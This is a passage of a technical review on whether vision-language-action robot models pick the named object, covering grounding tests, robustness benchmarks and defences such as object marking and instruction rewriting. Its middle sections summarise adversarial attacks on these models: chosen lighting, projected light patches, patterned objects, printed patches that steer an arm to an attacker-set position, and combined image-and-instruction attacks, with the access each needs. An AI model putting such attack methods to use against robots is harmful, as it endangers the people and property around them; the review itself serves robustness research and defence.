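The team then removed the training object from the scene in 15 of the tasks and gave the same instructions. π0.5 touched the named object in 68.5 per cent of runs, up from 39.3, and π0 in 92.7 per cent, up from 70.9. Some of that gain may be luck, since fewer objects remained to touch. But the robots could evidently reach many of the named objects that they had not touched before.

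π0.5 had the same trouble on a real arm. The team gave it 20 demonstrations of taking the middle one of three identical white cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left or right cup, it touched the correct one in only 20 and 30 per cent of trials, with ten trials per instruction.

A network can contain the information it needs and still fail to use it. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenWAM, a world action model like DreamZero. It succeeded in 3.8 per cent of a set of picking tasks from LIBERO-CF. Amplifying the part of its internal activity that depended on the instruction raised this to 53.0 per cent without retraining. The network had encoded which object the instruction named, but a stronger signal from training had outweighed it.

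### Moving the target

Emukpere and colleagues measured how much a robot depends on knowing roughly where the target will be. In their simulator, an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen lie on a table, and the robot must grasp the one named in its instruction. They trained a separate version of SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, at each of four levels of randomness and tested each version at the level it was trained on.

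They used three measures. "Success" means that the robot holds the named object at the end. "Grasp-anything" means that it grasped any object at some point, even the wrong one. "Reach" means that the hand ended within 5 centimetres of the named object. Each row of the table covers 100 runs.

| Where each object could be | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own region of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
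| In its own region of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| In its own region of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere in an area of 35 × 50 cm | 2% | 12% | 4% |

A robot can achieve perfect reach in the smallest regions without using vision. The corner of a 4-by-6-centimetre region is 3.6 centimetres from its middle, so a hand that always goes to the middle will always be within the 5 centimetres needed to pass. In a 12-by-16-centimetre region, that hand would pass about 41 per cent of the time, because a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres covers 41 per cent of the region. SmolVLA passed every time, so it must have used the images to locate an object, but it may still have relied on the region to decide which object to reach for.

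A further test supports that explanation. The team returned to the smallest regions and trained SmolVLA with each object appearing in three of the five, then tested it with objects in their other two regions. Training had included every object and every region, but not these combinations. Success fell from 44 per cent to 0 and reach from 100 per cent to 2, while grasp-anything fell only from 57 per cent to 31.

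None of those 31 runs ended with the robot holding the right object. If it had grasped one of the five objects at random, it would have been right in about six runs, and the chance of it never being right would have been 0.8^31, or about one in a thousand. So the robot was probably going to places it had learned to connect with the object's name rather than guessing.

### Does the skill survive?

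Emukpere and colleagues conclude that these policies can still grasp objects but no longer pick the named one. The test with new combinations supports this fairly well, because the robot still grasped something more than half as often as before but almost never reached the right object.

The results with fully random placement support it much less well. The robot grasped an object in only 12 of 100 runs, down from 98 per cent. The team also ran the fully random test with a single object on the table, so the robot had no choice to make. SmolVLA grasped that object in 24 per cent of runs and held it at the end in 15 per cent. Removing the choice raised success from 2 to 15 per cent, but the other 85 per cent of runs failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object.

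The movement seems to survive. The team describes smooth, confident grasps aimed at seemingly arbitrary places. A robot that closes its gripper on an empty patch of table can perform the motion, but it can't find objects, named or not. In the 12 runs where SmolVLA did grasp one of five objects, it picked the right one at most twice (17 per cent), no better than the 20 per cent expected from a random pick.

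π0.5 did slightly better under full randomness, with 6 per cent success and 15 per cent for grasp-anything, but those counts are too small to rule out chance. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's success from 2 to 1 per cent and π0.5's from 4 to 6. The team infers that more data alone does not solve the problem. But at the default settings, training covers 30,000 batches of 128 samples, or 3.84 million in all, and 100,000 demonstrations contain about 5 million time steps. Neither model would have gone through the larger dataset even once. The team also froze π0.5's vision encoder and trained only the part that produces movements, which may have limited what it could learn about the objects.

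### Asking for something that is not there

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* describes a simpler check on a real arm. The team trained several VLAs on 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single grocery item on the table. They then put out one item, such as ketchup, and asked for either that item or one that was absent, such as mustard. A robot asked for mustard should leave the ketchup alone.

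π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 usually picked it up anyway. Across most mismatched pairs of four items, with 20 trials per pair, they took the wrong item at high rates, often above 75 per cent. In a larger test with 100 trials per model, π0.5 correctly held back in about 40 per cent of trials at most, and the other VLAs in about 10 to 15 per cent. (A system that the team built to mark the named object before the VLA acts held back in about 95 per cent.)

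The training explains much of this. Every demonstration had only one object to grasp and ended with a grasp, so a robot could copy them all without using the instruction. The same team tested new tablecloths and backdrops with one object on the table and an instruction that matched it. A robot that grasps whatever it sees could score 100 per cent on that test, so good results are no evidence of grounding.

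*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) reports a test in which the objects were more alike. The robot had learned to pack a red apple in a lunchbox, and the team replaced the apple with a red block. Of the three VLAs tested, all but π0.5 often grasped the block. The block matched the apple in both colour and position, so the test does not show which of the two caused the errors.

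In the same study, the robots had to take one of two objects, described either as red or blue or as top or bottom. In training, "red" always went with a downward movement. When the team put the red object on top, GR00T-N1.6 chose the correct object in only 5 per cent of trials for each colour word, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With "top" and "bottom" it was correct every time. It had apparently learned each colour word as a direction to move in, and a choice made that way would not change with the lighting.

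### Evidence that some models do look

π0.5 refused the red block in 85 per cent of trials in which the table was uncluttered. This is the best evidence here that a VLA checks what is in front of it, because a robot that simply went to the apple's usual place would have grasped the block every time.

However, π0.5 often stopped early in the test with colour words, and the team suspects that its learned movement conflicted with the image. A robot that stalls also leaves the block alone, so the 85 per cent may include trials in which it did not recognise anything. The refusals also did not carry over to a cluttered desk with objects in new places, where all three models often grasped things they should have left, such as a computer mouse when the task was to clear away rubbish.

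A robot can also resist distractors without identifying the named object. When Fei and colleagues added objects to the scene, π0 and four other models lost little success, but the target stayed in the same place. A robot that always reached for that place would have ignored the extra objects too. Moving the target reduced success much more.

The grocery-item tests removed that shortcut by placing the target and distractors at random. With no distractors, all the VLAs succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials. As the number of distractors rose towards seven, the ordinary VLAs' success rate fell below 10 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random pick among eight objects. Their training included no cluttered tables, so more varied demonstrations might give better results.

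### What a test has to vary

A test could place a red mug and a blue mug side by side, with the red mug on the left or the right, and ask the robot for either mug. This gives four combinations. The table shows where a robot would reach in each one if it had learned one of three shortcuts.

| Red mug is on the | Robot is asked for | Correct reach | Always goes left | Always takes the red mug | Has learned "red" as left and "blue" as right |
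|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Red mug | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Blue mug | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Right | Red mug | Right | Left | Right | Left |
| Right | Blue mug | Left | Left | Right | Right |

All three shortcuts are correct in the first row, the only row that a fixed layout and instruction would test. Each is correct in only two of the four rows. A robot that chooses at random gets all four right once in 16 attempts, so the test needs several pairs of objects.

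To measure the effect of lighting, researchers would run all four combinations under both lamps and record which mug the robot approaches first. A robot that always goes left would have a flip rate of zero and be right half the time under each lamp. If a robot chose correctly in all four combinations under the old lamp and kept doing so under the new one, its stability would be evidence of grounding. Emukpere et al., Fang et al. and Fei et al. did not combine their tests of word-following with changes in lighting or camera position, so they did not measure whether correct choices persist under those changes.

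Results also depend on how a test moves the target. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with success rates above 90 per cent on the standard LIBERO tasks fell to 0 when the team changed those tasks, and that they kept grasping after the target was replaced with an irrelevant object. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that the published code for *LIBERO-PRO* contains two position tests, one that swaps objects and one that moves only the target, in steps of an undefined unit. In the second test, OpenVLA and π0 fail beyond 0.2 and π0.5 fails beyond 0.4.

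Swapping the target with another object shows more clearly than moving the target alone whether the robot is returning to a place out of habit. After a swap, a robot that goes to the target's old place will grasp the other object. If only the target moves, the robot will close its gripper on nothing, which could also result from bad aim. Researchers should also use places where the robot has already practised grasping, as Emukpere and colleagues did with their new combinations, so that difficulty with an unfamiliar reach is not mistaken for a wrong choice of object.

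The test should also include trials in which the named object is missing and the robot should take nothing. Each needs a matching trial with the object present under the same lighting. Otherwise, a robot that stalls whenever the light is dim would appear to have noticed that the object was missing.

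## How much worse are changes chosen to cause failure?

Most robustness tests vary the lighting, camera or clutter at random or in fixed steps and average the results. The average estimates how often a robot will fail when nobody chooses the conditions to make it fail. An attacker or a cautious tester would instead search for the condition that does the most harm.

### The average and the worst of 100 lamp settings

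Suppose a lamp has 100 settings, and someone asks a robot for the red mug many times under each. If w(s) is the wrong-object rate at setting s, then:

average = (w(1) + w(2) + ... + w(100)) / 100

worst case = the largest of w(1), w(2), ..., w(100)

The table compares the wrong-object rates of two invented robots.

| Robot | Settings 1 to 96 | Settings 97 to 100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
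| A | 0% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Robot A makes fewer mistakes than Robot B when the lamp settings are random. But someone who controls the lamp can make Robot A take the wrong mug every time, while choosing the settings doesn't make Robot B fail more often.

A short test can miss the problem. If a researcher tries 20 of the 100 settings at random, there is a 40 per cent chance that they miss all four bad ones and Robot A gets a perfect score.

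A search for the worst setting can instead overstate the error rate. Robot B's true error rate is 10 per cent at every setting. If the researcher runs it ten times at each one, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one setting will show four or more wrong choices through luck alone, giving a measured worst case of 40 per cent or higher. To get a fair figure, the researcher has to run the chosen setting again with new trials.

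### Searching for the worst picture of an object

Several of these searches used CLIP models, which score how well an image matches each label in a list. Many VLMs use a CLIP model's image encoder. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, used generative models to redraw the main object in a photograph after turning, moving or resizing it. They searched for the pose that most lowered the correct label's score. Turning an object shows the camera a different side of it, much as moving the camera would, but the background stays the same.

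In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search over lighting, which they call the Illumination Transformation Attack. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched for a small patch of coloured light to project onto a scene. The table shows how often one CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, gave the right label.

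| What changed | Original photographs | Random change | Chosen change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's pose | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| Lighting | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Patch of projected light | 97% | – | 29% |

Random changes already caused a large part of the loss, and some of that loss may come from the editing. On a four-point scale of naturalness, GPT-4o gave the original images 3.65, the randomly relit images 2.56 and the worst-case images 2.11, so the worst-case lighting did not look entirely natural.

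The gap between chosen and random poses was much smaller when models had to answer questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.4 per cent to 56.3 with random poses and 50.3 with chosen ones. LLaVA-1.5's fell from 68.6 per cent to 56.3 with random poses and 53.8 with chosen ones. This may be because the search for poses targeted the object's label, not the answers to these questions.

Ruan and colleagues also turned 12 real objects to match poses the search had found, and filmed them. OpenCLIP recognised the objects in 51.3 per cent of the video frames. It had recognised them in every image of their natural poses and in none of the generated images, so about half of the effect remained with real objects. The comparison did not include random poses, so it does not show how much of that effect came from the search.

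The patch of projected light recolours part of the scene much as a translucent sticker would, unlike an ordinary change of lamp. When Zhao and colleagues shone such patches on real objects, VLMs called a computer mouse a remote control and a backpack a vase. A robot asked for the remote control could therefore go to the mouse, but none of these three studies used a robot. Results with real light also differed from those with edited photographs. OpenAI's CLIP model was the easiest of four to fool in edited photographs but among those fooled less often by real light.

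### Ordinary things in unlucky places

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) extended the search to robots in the LIBERO simulator. They varied the position, spread and strength of a light, the orientation of important objects, and the position of an everyday picture, such as a barcode, that lay on the tabletop without covering the objects. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO task sets.

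| Model | No change | Random light | Worst light | Random picture position | Worst picture position | Random object pose | Worst object pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 62.0 | 37.0 | 67.0 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 17.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 |
| UniVLA | 92.7 | 87.5 | 65.5 | 85.7 | 36.2 | 50.5 | 12.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 14.0 |

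A picture placed at random lowered π0.5's success rate by 8 percentage points, while the same kind of picture in the worst place lowered it by 42. Testing only random placements would therefore make the robot look fairly safe. Even the worst lighting did much less harm to π0.5, which fits its high scores under altered lighting in LIBERO-Plus.

The largest losses came from changing the objects' poses, but these losses are the weakest evidence about which object the robot chose. The search allowed any orientation, including a cup on its side, so an object could be easy to recognise but hard to grip.

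Liu and colleagues did not count how often a robot chose the wrong object. They describe robots that put things in the wrong place after pose changes, grasped objects incompletely under altered light, and moved back and forth or lost contact when a picture lay on the table. All three kinds of change also caused failures on a real arm, often with jerky movements.

The worst conditions seem to occupy a small part of the range. On one task set, π0.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of trials with the picture in the worst positions. When the team spread the positions ten times as widely around the worst ones, the success rate rose to 83 per cent, the same as for random positions.

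Random changes can also cause most of the failures that chosen changes do, as slight image rotations did with VIMA. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* compared random spotlights with ones chosen to cause failure, using SmolVLA in simulation. On the task set with grocery items, success fell from 89.4 per cent to 7.8 per cent with random spotlights and to 0 with the chosen one. A few random trials would therefore have revealed this weakness without any search. SmolVLA may have been unusually fragile because its training images had no shadows or reflections, whereas every test did.

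Spotlights chosen to cause failure moved the hand of the robot controlled by SmolVLA as much as 115.5 centimetres from its normal path. This suggests the robot lost control of the movement rather than reaching for the wrong object, since a neighbouring object would usually be much closer.

### Objects and patches designed to cause failure

An attacker can also design an object's appearance and leave it where the robot will see it. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a patterned ball, 6 centimetres across, in a robot's workspace. They tested π0 and RDT, another VLA, on 13 simulated two-armed tasks, with ten random starts per task.

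In simple scenes, the ball lowered π0's average success rate from 75.1 to 36.4 per cent. In scenes that already had random lighting, altered materials and irrelevant objects, it lowered the rate from 35.4 to 1.9 per cent. The two drops are similar in percentage points, but relative robustness, the share of the original success rate that remained, was 48 per cent in the simple scenes and only 5 per cent in the others. RDT showed the same pattern.

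The effect also appeared on a real two-armed robot. Across five tasks, π0's success rate fell from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent and RDT's from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues measured success and how far the arm strayed from its normal path, but not which object it took. They reported no test with a plain ball, so part of the drop could come from having an extra object on the table.

Two studies of flat patches include that kind of control. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using full access to FastWAM, then tried it on LaWAM, another robot model, without using LaWAM's internals. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested OpenVLA. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO.

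| Model | No patch | Ordinary or random patch | Designed patch | Share of the loss from the ordinary or random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 55% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 12% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% | 26% |

If the ball behaves like these patches, its pattern probably matters, but a plain ball could cause anywhere from a small part of the loss to about half of it.

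In *One Patch, Many Policies*, the attacker can put the patch beneath an object to make the robot have trouble handling it. This is different from making the robot take another object, and so is the result of a real-arm test in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, where a printed patch made the arm move to a position set by the attacker and stay there. When the team removed the patch, the arm went back to putting a slice of bread in a basket.

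*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) comes closest to showing a real robot choosing the wrong object. A printed patch in the camera's view lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. Examples show the robot handling objects incorrectly, but the reported figures are success rates, which don't separate wrong choices of object from other failures.

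### When the attacker also changes the words

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on the camera image, the instruction or both. In simulation, with five trials per task, OpenVLA failed every time when the image contained a designed patch on the robot's arm, and in about 75 per cent of trials when the patch looked like a small object in the scene. *Eva-VLA* reports that OpenVLA fails about 24 per cent of the time on these task sets without any change, so the patch did not cause all of these failures.

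Random noise across the whole image caused failure in 48 to 85 per cent of trials, depending on its type. The most harmful noise caused failure more often than the patch that looked like an object, even though nobody had designed the noise for this model. A chosen change has to be at least as harmful as a random one only when both come from the same set of possible changes, and these two affect different parts of the image.

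Attacks that changed both the image and the instruction, so that the words no longer matched the right parts of the picture, caused failure in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. These figures are hard to compare with those for lighting or viewpoint, because changing the instruction can change which object is correct.

The one clear example of a robot picking the wrong object has the same problem. Yan and colleagues replaced "the black bowl" with "the one", and the robot grasped something else. The new instruction no longer named the bowl, so the mistake does not show that the robot would confuse the bowl with another object when asked for it by name.

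### What an attacker needs

These attacks differ in how much access to the model they require. Many are "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's outputs but not its internal calculations. "White-box" attacks use the internal calculations too.

| Source | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Label scores from a similar model | The object's pose |
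| *When Lighting Deceives* | Label scores from a similar model | The lighting in the image |
| Zhao and colleagues | Label scores from a similar model | A light aimed at the scene |
| *Eva-VLA* | The robot's movements and whether it succeeds | A lamp, a picture on the table or an object's pose |
| Yang and colleagues | The robot's movements and whether it succeeds | One object in the workspace |
| Yan and colleagues | The model's internals for designed patches and combined attacks, nothing for noise | The camera image, and in some attacks the instruction |

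A black-box attack can still require extensive access to the model. Yang and colleagues needed about a week of computing for each combination of model and task. An attacker with a simulator and a copy of the model could do that work in private, but one who could only watch a robot in someone's kitchen would have far fewer chances to test changes.

### Does the worst case matter without an attacker?

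If conditions change at random and mistakes have minor consequences, the average is more useful than the worst case, which would make Robot A look useless even though it nearly always works.

But real conditions often stay the same for a long time. Suppose 100 households each have a copy of Robot A and a lamp fixed at a different one of the 100 settings. Four households would get the wrong mug every time they asked, though the average error rate across all 100 would still be 4 per cent.

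A worst-case result is also more relevant to accidents if the condition could arise by chance. A magazine can land anywhere on a table, so the picture positions in *Eva-VLA* are relevant to ordinary use, although the worst ones seem to be rare. Nobody will accidentally leave a ball on the counter with exactly the pattern needed to cause failure, so that result is mainly evidence about security.

If no one is attacking the robot, the average failure rate over the worst tenth of settings may be a better guide than either extreme. That average is 10 per cent for Robot B and 40 per cent for Robot A, because four of Robot A's ten worst settings always cause a wrong choice. A tester must still weight the settings by how often they occur where the robot is used, since a lamp position that is rare in a simulator may match the evening sun in a particular kitchen.

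## What reduces wrong choices, and can a robot catch one before it grasps?

Designers can reduce wrong choices by changing the robot's training, the images it receives or the wording of its instructions. The robot can also check its choice before or during the reach and stop if the check fails. Checks take time, and they sometimes stop a robot that was about to grasp the right object.

### Marking the object before the arm moves

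A VLA can't reach for a blue mug by mistake if the image shows only the red mug it should pick up and the box the mug belongs in. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* presents OBEYED-VLA, a five-step system that removes everything except the target object and its destination from the images before passing them to π0 or π0-FAST.

1. A segmentation network outlines every object in the images from an external camera and a wrist camera.
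2. A VLM, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, lists the objects that the instruction involves, such as a ketchup bottle and a bin.
3. Software prints a number on each outlined object in the external image, and the VLM gives the numbers of the objects on its list.
4. The VLM receives a cut-out picture of each chosen object and finds the same object among the numbered ones in the wrist image.
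5. The system blanks out everything else, replaces the colours of the remaining objects with estimated depth, and passes the result to the VLA.

The VLM chooses an object in the external image once, at the start, and software then tracks that object. A lamp coming on halfway through therefore can't change the VLM's choice in that view. But a wrong choice at the start lasts for the whole run.

The team tested OBEYED-VLA on a real arm in four scenarios. In the first, the robot had to put a named grocery item in a bin. With one, four and seven distractors on the table, the π0 version succeeded in 92.7, 85.0 and 79.2 per cent of trials, while the ordinary VLAs fell below 10 per cent with seven. The second was the absent-item test described earlier, in which OBEYED-VLA nearly always held back. It also succeeded in 93.8 per cent of trials when the requested item was alone on the table, so it was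 not simply refusing to act.

In the third scenario, with new tablecloths, backdrops and coloured paper, the success rate stayed at 80 per cent or above. In the fourth, none of the items on the table had appeared in the robot's training. The next table shows how much each part of the system contributed to π0's success rate, including in the fourth scenario.

| What π0 received | Named item, four distractors | "Left", "middle" or "right" item of three | Named item, four distractors, all items new |
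|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Objects marked separately in each camera's image | 71% | 37% | 57% |
| Objects matched between the cameras | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| Objects matched, depth instead of colour | 85% | 73% | 78% |

Marking alone brought most of the gain for named items. For instructions such as "the left object", matching the cameras added 33 points, compared with 17 for marking alone, because marking each view separately often selected a conspicuous but wrong object in the wrist view. Depth helped mainly with new items.

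The comparison favours marking, because all the robots had trained on scenes with a single item. Pasting distractors into the training images, which helped ACT, might have reduced its advantage.

Most of the remaining failures were bad grasps, in which the right item slipped or the gripper knocked into it. Less often, one bottle hid part of another and the system marked both as one object. The team did not change the lighting or move the cameras. Removing colour should protect the VLA from a coloured lamp, but the VLM still chooses from colour images, so the lamp could make it pick the wrong mug.

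Marking raised the time for each planning cycle from 0.15 to 0.78 seconds. The team then ran the depth estimation in parallel and called the VLM again only when objects appeared or disappeared. With these changes, an average run took 29.8 seconds, compared with 26.5 for π0 alone.

### When the mark is on the wrong bowl

Marking makes the choice visible before the arm moves, but the mark can still be wrong. *FIT-MAC* adds marking and monitoring to an existing VLA. In one run, the instruction was to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. Grounding DINO found the bowls in the image, but a VLM selected the one next to a ramekin (a small baking dish), and the controller grasped that bowl as directed.

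The system recorded the VLM's selection before the grasp, so a person or a second model could compare it with the instruction.

### A better choice or a better grip?

*Pointing-VLA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that marks places in an image without writing coordinates as text. To pick up an object, the model scores each part of the image as a place to grip and chooses the highest-scoring spot. To put it down, the model outputs a single point. Training raised the scores of spots on the target and lowered those on distractors. Each output took about 0.4 seconds, while the model it was built on took 3 seconds to write out coordinates.

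The team used these marks to guide π0.5 on a real arm, which had to lift a white part and stand it upright in a green tray. The number of successful trials rose from 79 to 121 out of 150.

| Scene | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with marks |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 20 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Yellow cylinder nearby | 26 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Red cylinder nearby | 33 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

π0.5 alone did worst when there was no distractor, and marking helped at least as much there as in the other scenes. The gain therefore seems to come from better aim, not better choices. Failed grasps fell from 47 to 16 and failures at the tray from 13 to 4, while failures in between rose from 8 to 9. The team did not count how often the robot went for a cylinder.

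In a separate simulated test of the choice itself, the robot had to pick up a block of a named colour and stack it. It chose the right block in all 48 trials and completed the task in 43. With so few trials, the true rate of wrong choices could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

### Describing the object in words the robot can use

A VLA may also go to the wrong object because it only weakly links a word in the instruction to what the camera shows. In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to rewrite each instruction as a short description of how the object looks. They tried groups of rewrites in a simulator and reinforced the ones that led the robot to succeed, without changing the VLA.

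They then tested the rewrites on a real arm controlled by MolmoAct2. Three objects lay in front of the gripper, and a trial succeeded if the gripper reached the area above the named one. This measures the robot's choice of object much more directly than whole-task success does.

| Instruction: "pick up the ..." | Rewritten as | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| cucumber | green cucumber | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
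| charger | white cylinder | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| toy baguette | brown round object | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| tape | black circle | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| toy building block | brown cylinder | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All | | 26 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

The 95 per cent intervals for the totals, 39 to 65 per cent and 63 to 86 per cent, barely overlap, so the improvement is probably real. The wrong-object rate in the trials fell from at most 48 per cent to at most 24 per cent. These are upper limits because the gripper may have reached no object in some of the failed trials.

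Rewriting the instruction helps most when the original words are hard to connect to the picture. In simulated tasks where the robot had to put an object on a card showing a named symbol, shape or colour, rewriting raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 24.4 to 63.9 per cent. In two sets of tasks with several ordinary objects, the rate rose only from 57.0 to 64.0 per cent.

A rewrite can also name the wrong thing. The team used a VLM to check 6,416 rewrites, and it flagged 1.11 per cent as changing the object or its destination. The checker was from the same model family as the rewriter, so it may have missed errors common to both. About 85 per cent of the rewrites mentioned a colour, which could cause problems under coloured light, where a white charger may look pink.

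The robot needs only one extra VLM call per task. Most of the computation is in training, which took 76,800 simulated attempts and 83 hours on two H100 processors for the π0 version. The rewriter used on the real arm was trained with π0 in simulation and worked with MolmoAct2 without further training.

### Training for the same movement in altered images

In Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, the robot learns to make the same movement when something alters its input. The training minimises the sum of three errors:

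total error = error on the normal input + error on an altered input + error when the movement is disturbed

To choose the alteration for each training step, the method takes the one with the highest value of:

r + α √(log n / k)

Here r is how much the alteration has recently raised the error, n is the number of steps so far, k is how many times the method has used that alteration, and α is a constant. The first term leads the method to choose alterations that have recently raised the error most, and the second leads it to retry ones it has seldom used.

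The table shows success rates on LIBERO for π0, for a version of π0 trained on randomly selected alterations, and for RobustVLA.

| Change | π0 | Random alterations | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Colours of the image | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 72.3% | 92.7% |
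| Irrelevant objects | 93.1% | 80.8% | 94.2% |

Random alterations helped with rotation but reduced success under the other changes in the table. RobustVLA gained about 20 points for rotated and shifted images and almost nothing for lighting, which had barely reduced π0's success. It runs as fast as π0 because all the extra work happens in training.

The team tested π0 and RobustVLA on bowl-picking with a real arm, under changed lighting, extra objects, image noise, motor errors and garbled speech. π0 succeeded in 37.5 per cent of these trials after 25 demonstrations and 65.0 per cent after 100, while RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5 and 95.0 per cent. These figures combine all the disturbances, so they don't show how much the training helped with lighting.

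The tests also don't show whether RobustVLA chooses the right object more often, because Guo and colleagues measured only success. Consistency training, even when it pairs images from different cameras, doesn't correct a robot that always reaches for the mug's usual place unless the demonstrations vary which object is correct and where it stands.

### Asking again with a slightly altered image

A robot can check a choice by altering the image slightly and asking the VLM again. Suppose the VLM puts the red mug at pixel column 288. The robot shifts the image 12 pixels to the right and repeats the question. If the new answer is column 300, subtracting the shift gives 288, so the choice is the same. If the new answer is column 412, subtracting the shift gives 400, the centre of the blue mug, so the robot should stop.

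Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how well this kind of stability predicts a correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7 per cent of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Among the 71 per cent of questions where its answer stayed the same in all altered images, it was right 88 per cent of the time. (This 71 per cent is somewhat higher than the 64 per cent implied by the flip rate given earlier. The paper reports both figures.)

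The table applies their results to 100 questions and shows what would happen if the model refused to answer whenever its answers differed. The stricter checks also reword the question in 10 ways and translate it into 11 languages.

| What has to leave the answer unchanged | Extra queries | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 100 | 21 | 0 |
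| Altered images | 27 | 71 | 9 | 16 |
| Altered images and rewording | 37 | 55 | 6 | 30 |
| Altered images, rewording and translation | 48 | 43 | 4 | 40 |

The image check would prevent about 13 of the 21 wrong answers but cause 29 refusals, or 2.3 refusals for each error prevented. Switching to the strictest check would add 28 refusals and prevent only about 5 more errors, or roughly 6 refusals for each. That might be worthwhile for a robot handling medicines, but probably not for one fetching mugs.

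The queries also take time. OBEYED-VLA needed 0.41 seconds to match objects in the wrist image, and at that rate 27 queries in a row would take 11 seconds. Running fewer queries would be faster but would miss more unstable answers. As described earlier, when an image had an unstable answer, about five of its 27 alterations changed that answer on average. Repeating the query with one randomly chosen alteration would therefore expose an unstable answer only about a fifth of the time, and five repeats would expose about two thirds of unstable answers at best.

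The robot could instead treat unstable answers from other models as a warning. The team trained a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash was right, based on how stable smaller open models' answers were. When set so that 92 per cent of the answers it accepted were right, the classifier accepted 40 per cent of Gemini's right answers. Using Gemini's own confidence at the same level of accuracy, only 21 per cent were accepted. But even the classifier would reject about 64 of every 100 answers, and 49 of those would have been right.

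These results come from questions about photographs, so the rates may differ for a robot choosing between mugs. The check also can't catch an error that the model repeats on every altered image. For example, if a pink lamp makes the orange block look red, the block will still look red after the picture is shifted by a few pixels.

### How much a majority vote adds

Instead of stopping when answers differ, a robot can take a vote. Suppose there are two mugs and three views that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three views are right or exactly two are:

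0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If a model picks the right object 80 per cent of the time from each of three views, and its errors are independent between views, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If all three views are always wrong in the same scenes, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single view.

Different VLMs' errors are usually partly correlated. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, measured this correlation when models had to find a described object among others of the same type. It was 0.63 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families.

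A simple calculation shows what such correlations would do to the vote. Suppose the three views are all right or all wrong together in a share c of scenes and independent in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then c, and the majority is right with probability:

0.8c + 0.896(1 − c)

Rosenfeld and colleagues' results give a rough correlation between a single model's errors on original images and its errors on altered versions. About 7 per cent of the altered images changed the model's answer. For two-choice questions and an accuracy of 78.7 per cent, this implies a correlation of about 0.79, assuming the alterations don't change the accuracy.

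The table also shows what happens if the robot acts only when all three views agree.

| Source of the three views | Correlation | Majority right | All agree and are right | All agree and are wrong | Disagree, so the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 89.6% | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48.0% |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 85.1% | 64.7% | 9.8% | 25.4% |
| Models from one family | 0.63 | 83.6% | 69.3% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
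| One model, altered images | 0.79 | 82.0% | 74.0% | 16.0% | 10.1% |
| Errors always coincide | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Requiring one model to choose the same object across altered versions of an image would cut wrong choices only from 20 to 16 per cent. Requiring models from different families to agree would halve wrong choices, but the robot would stop at a quarter of requests.

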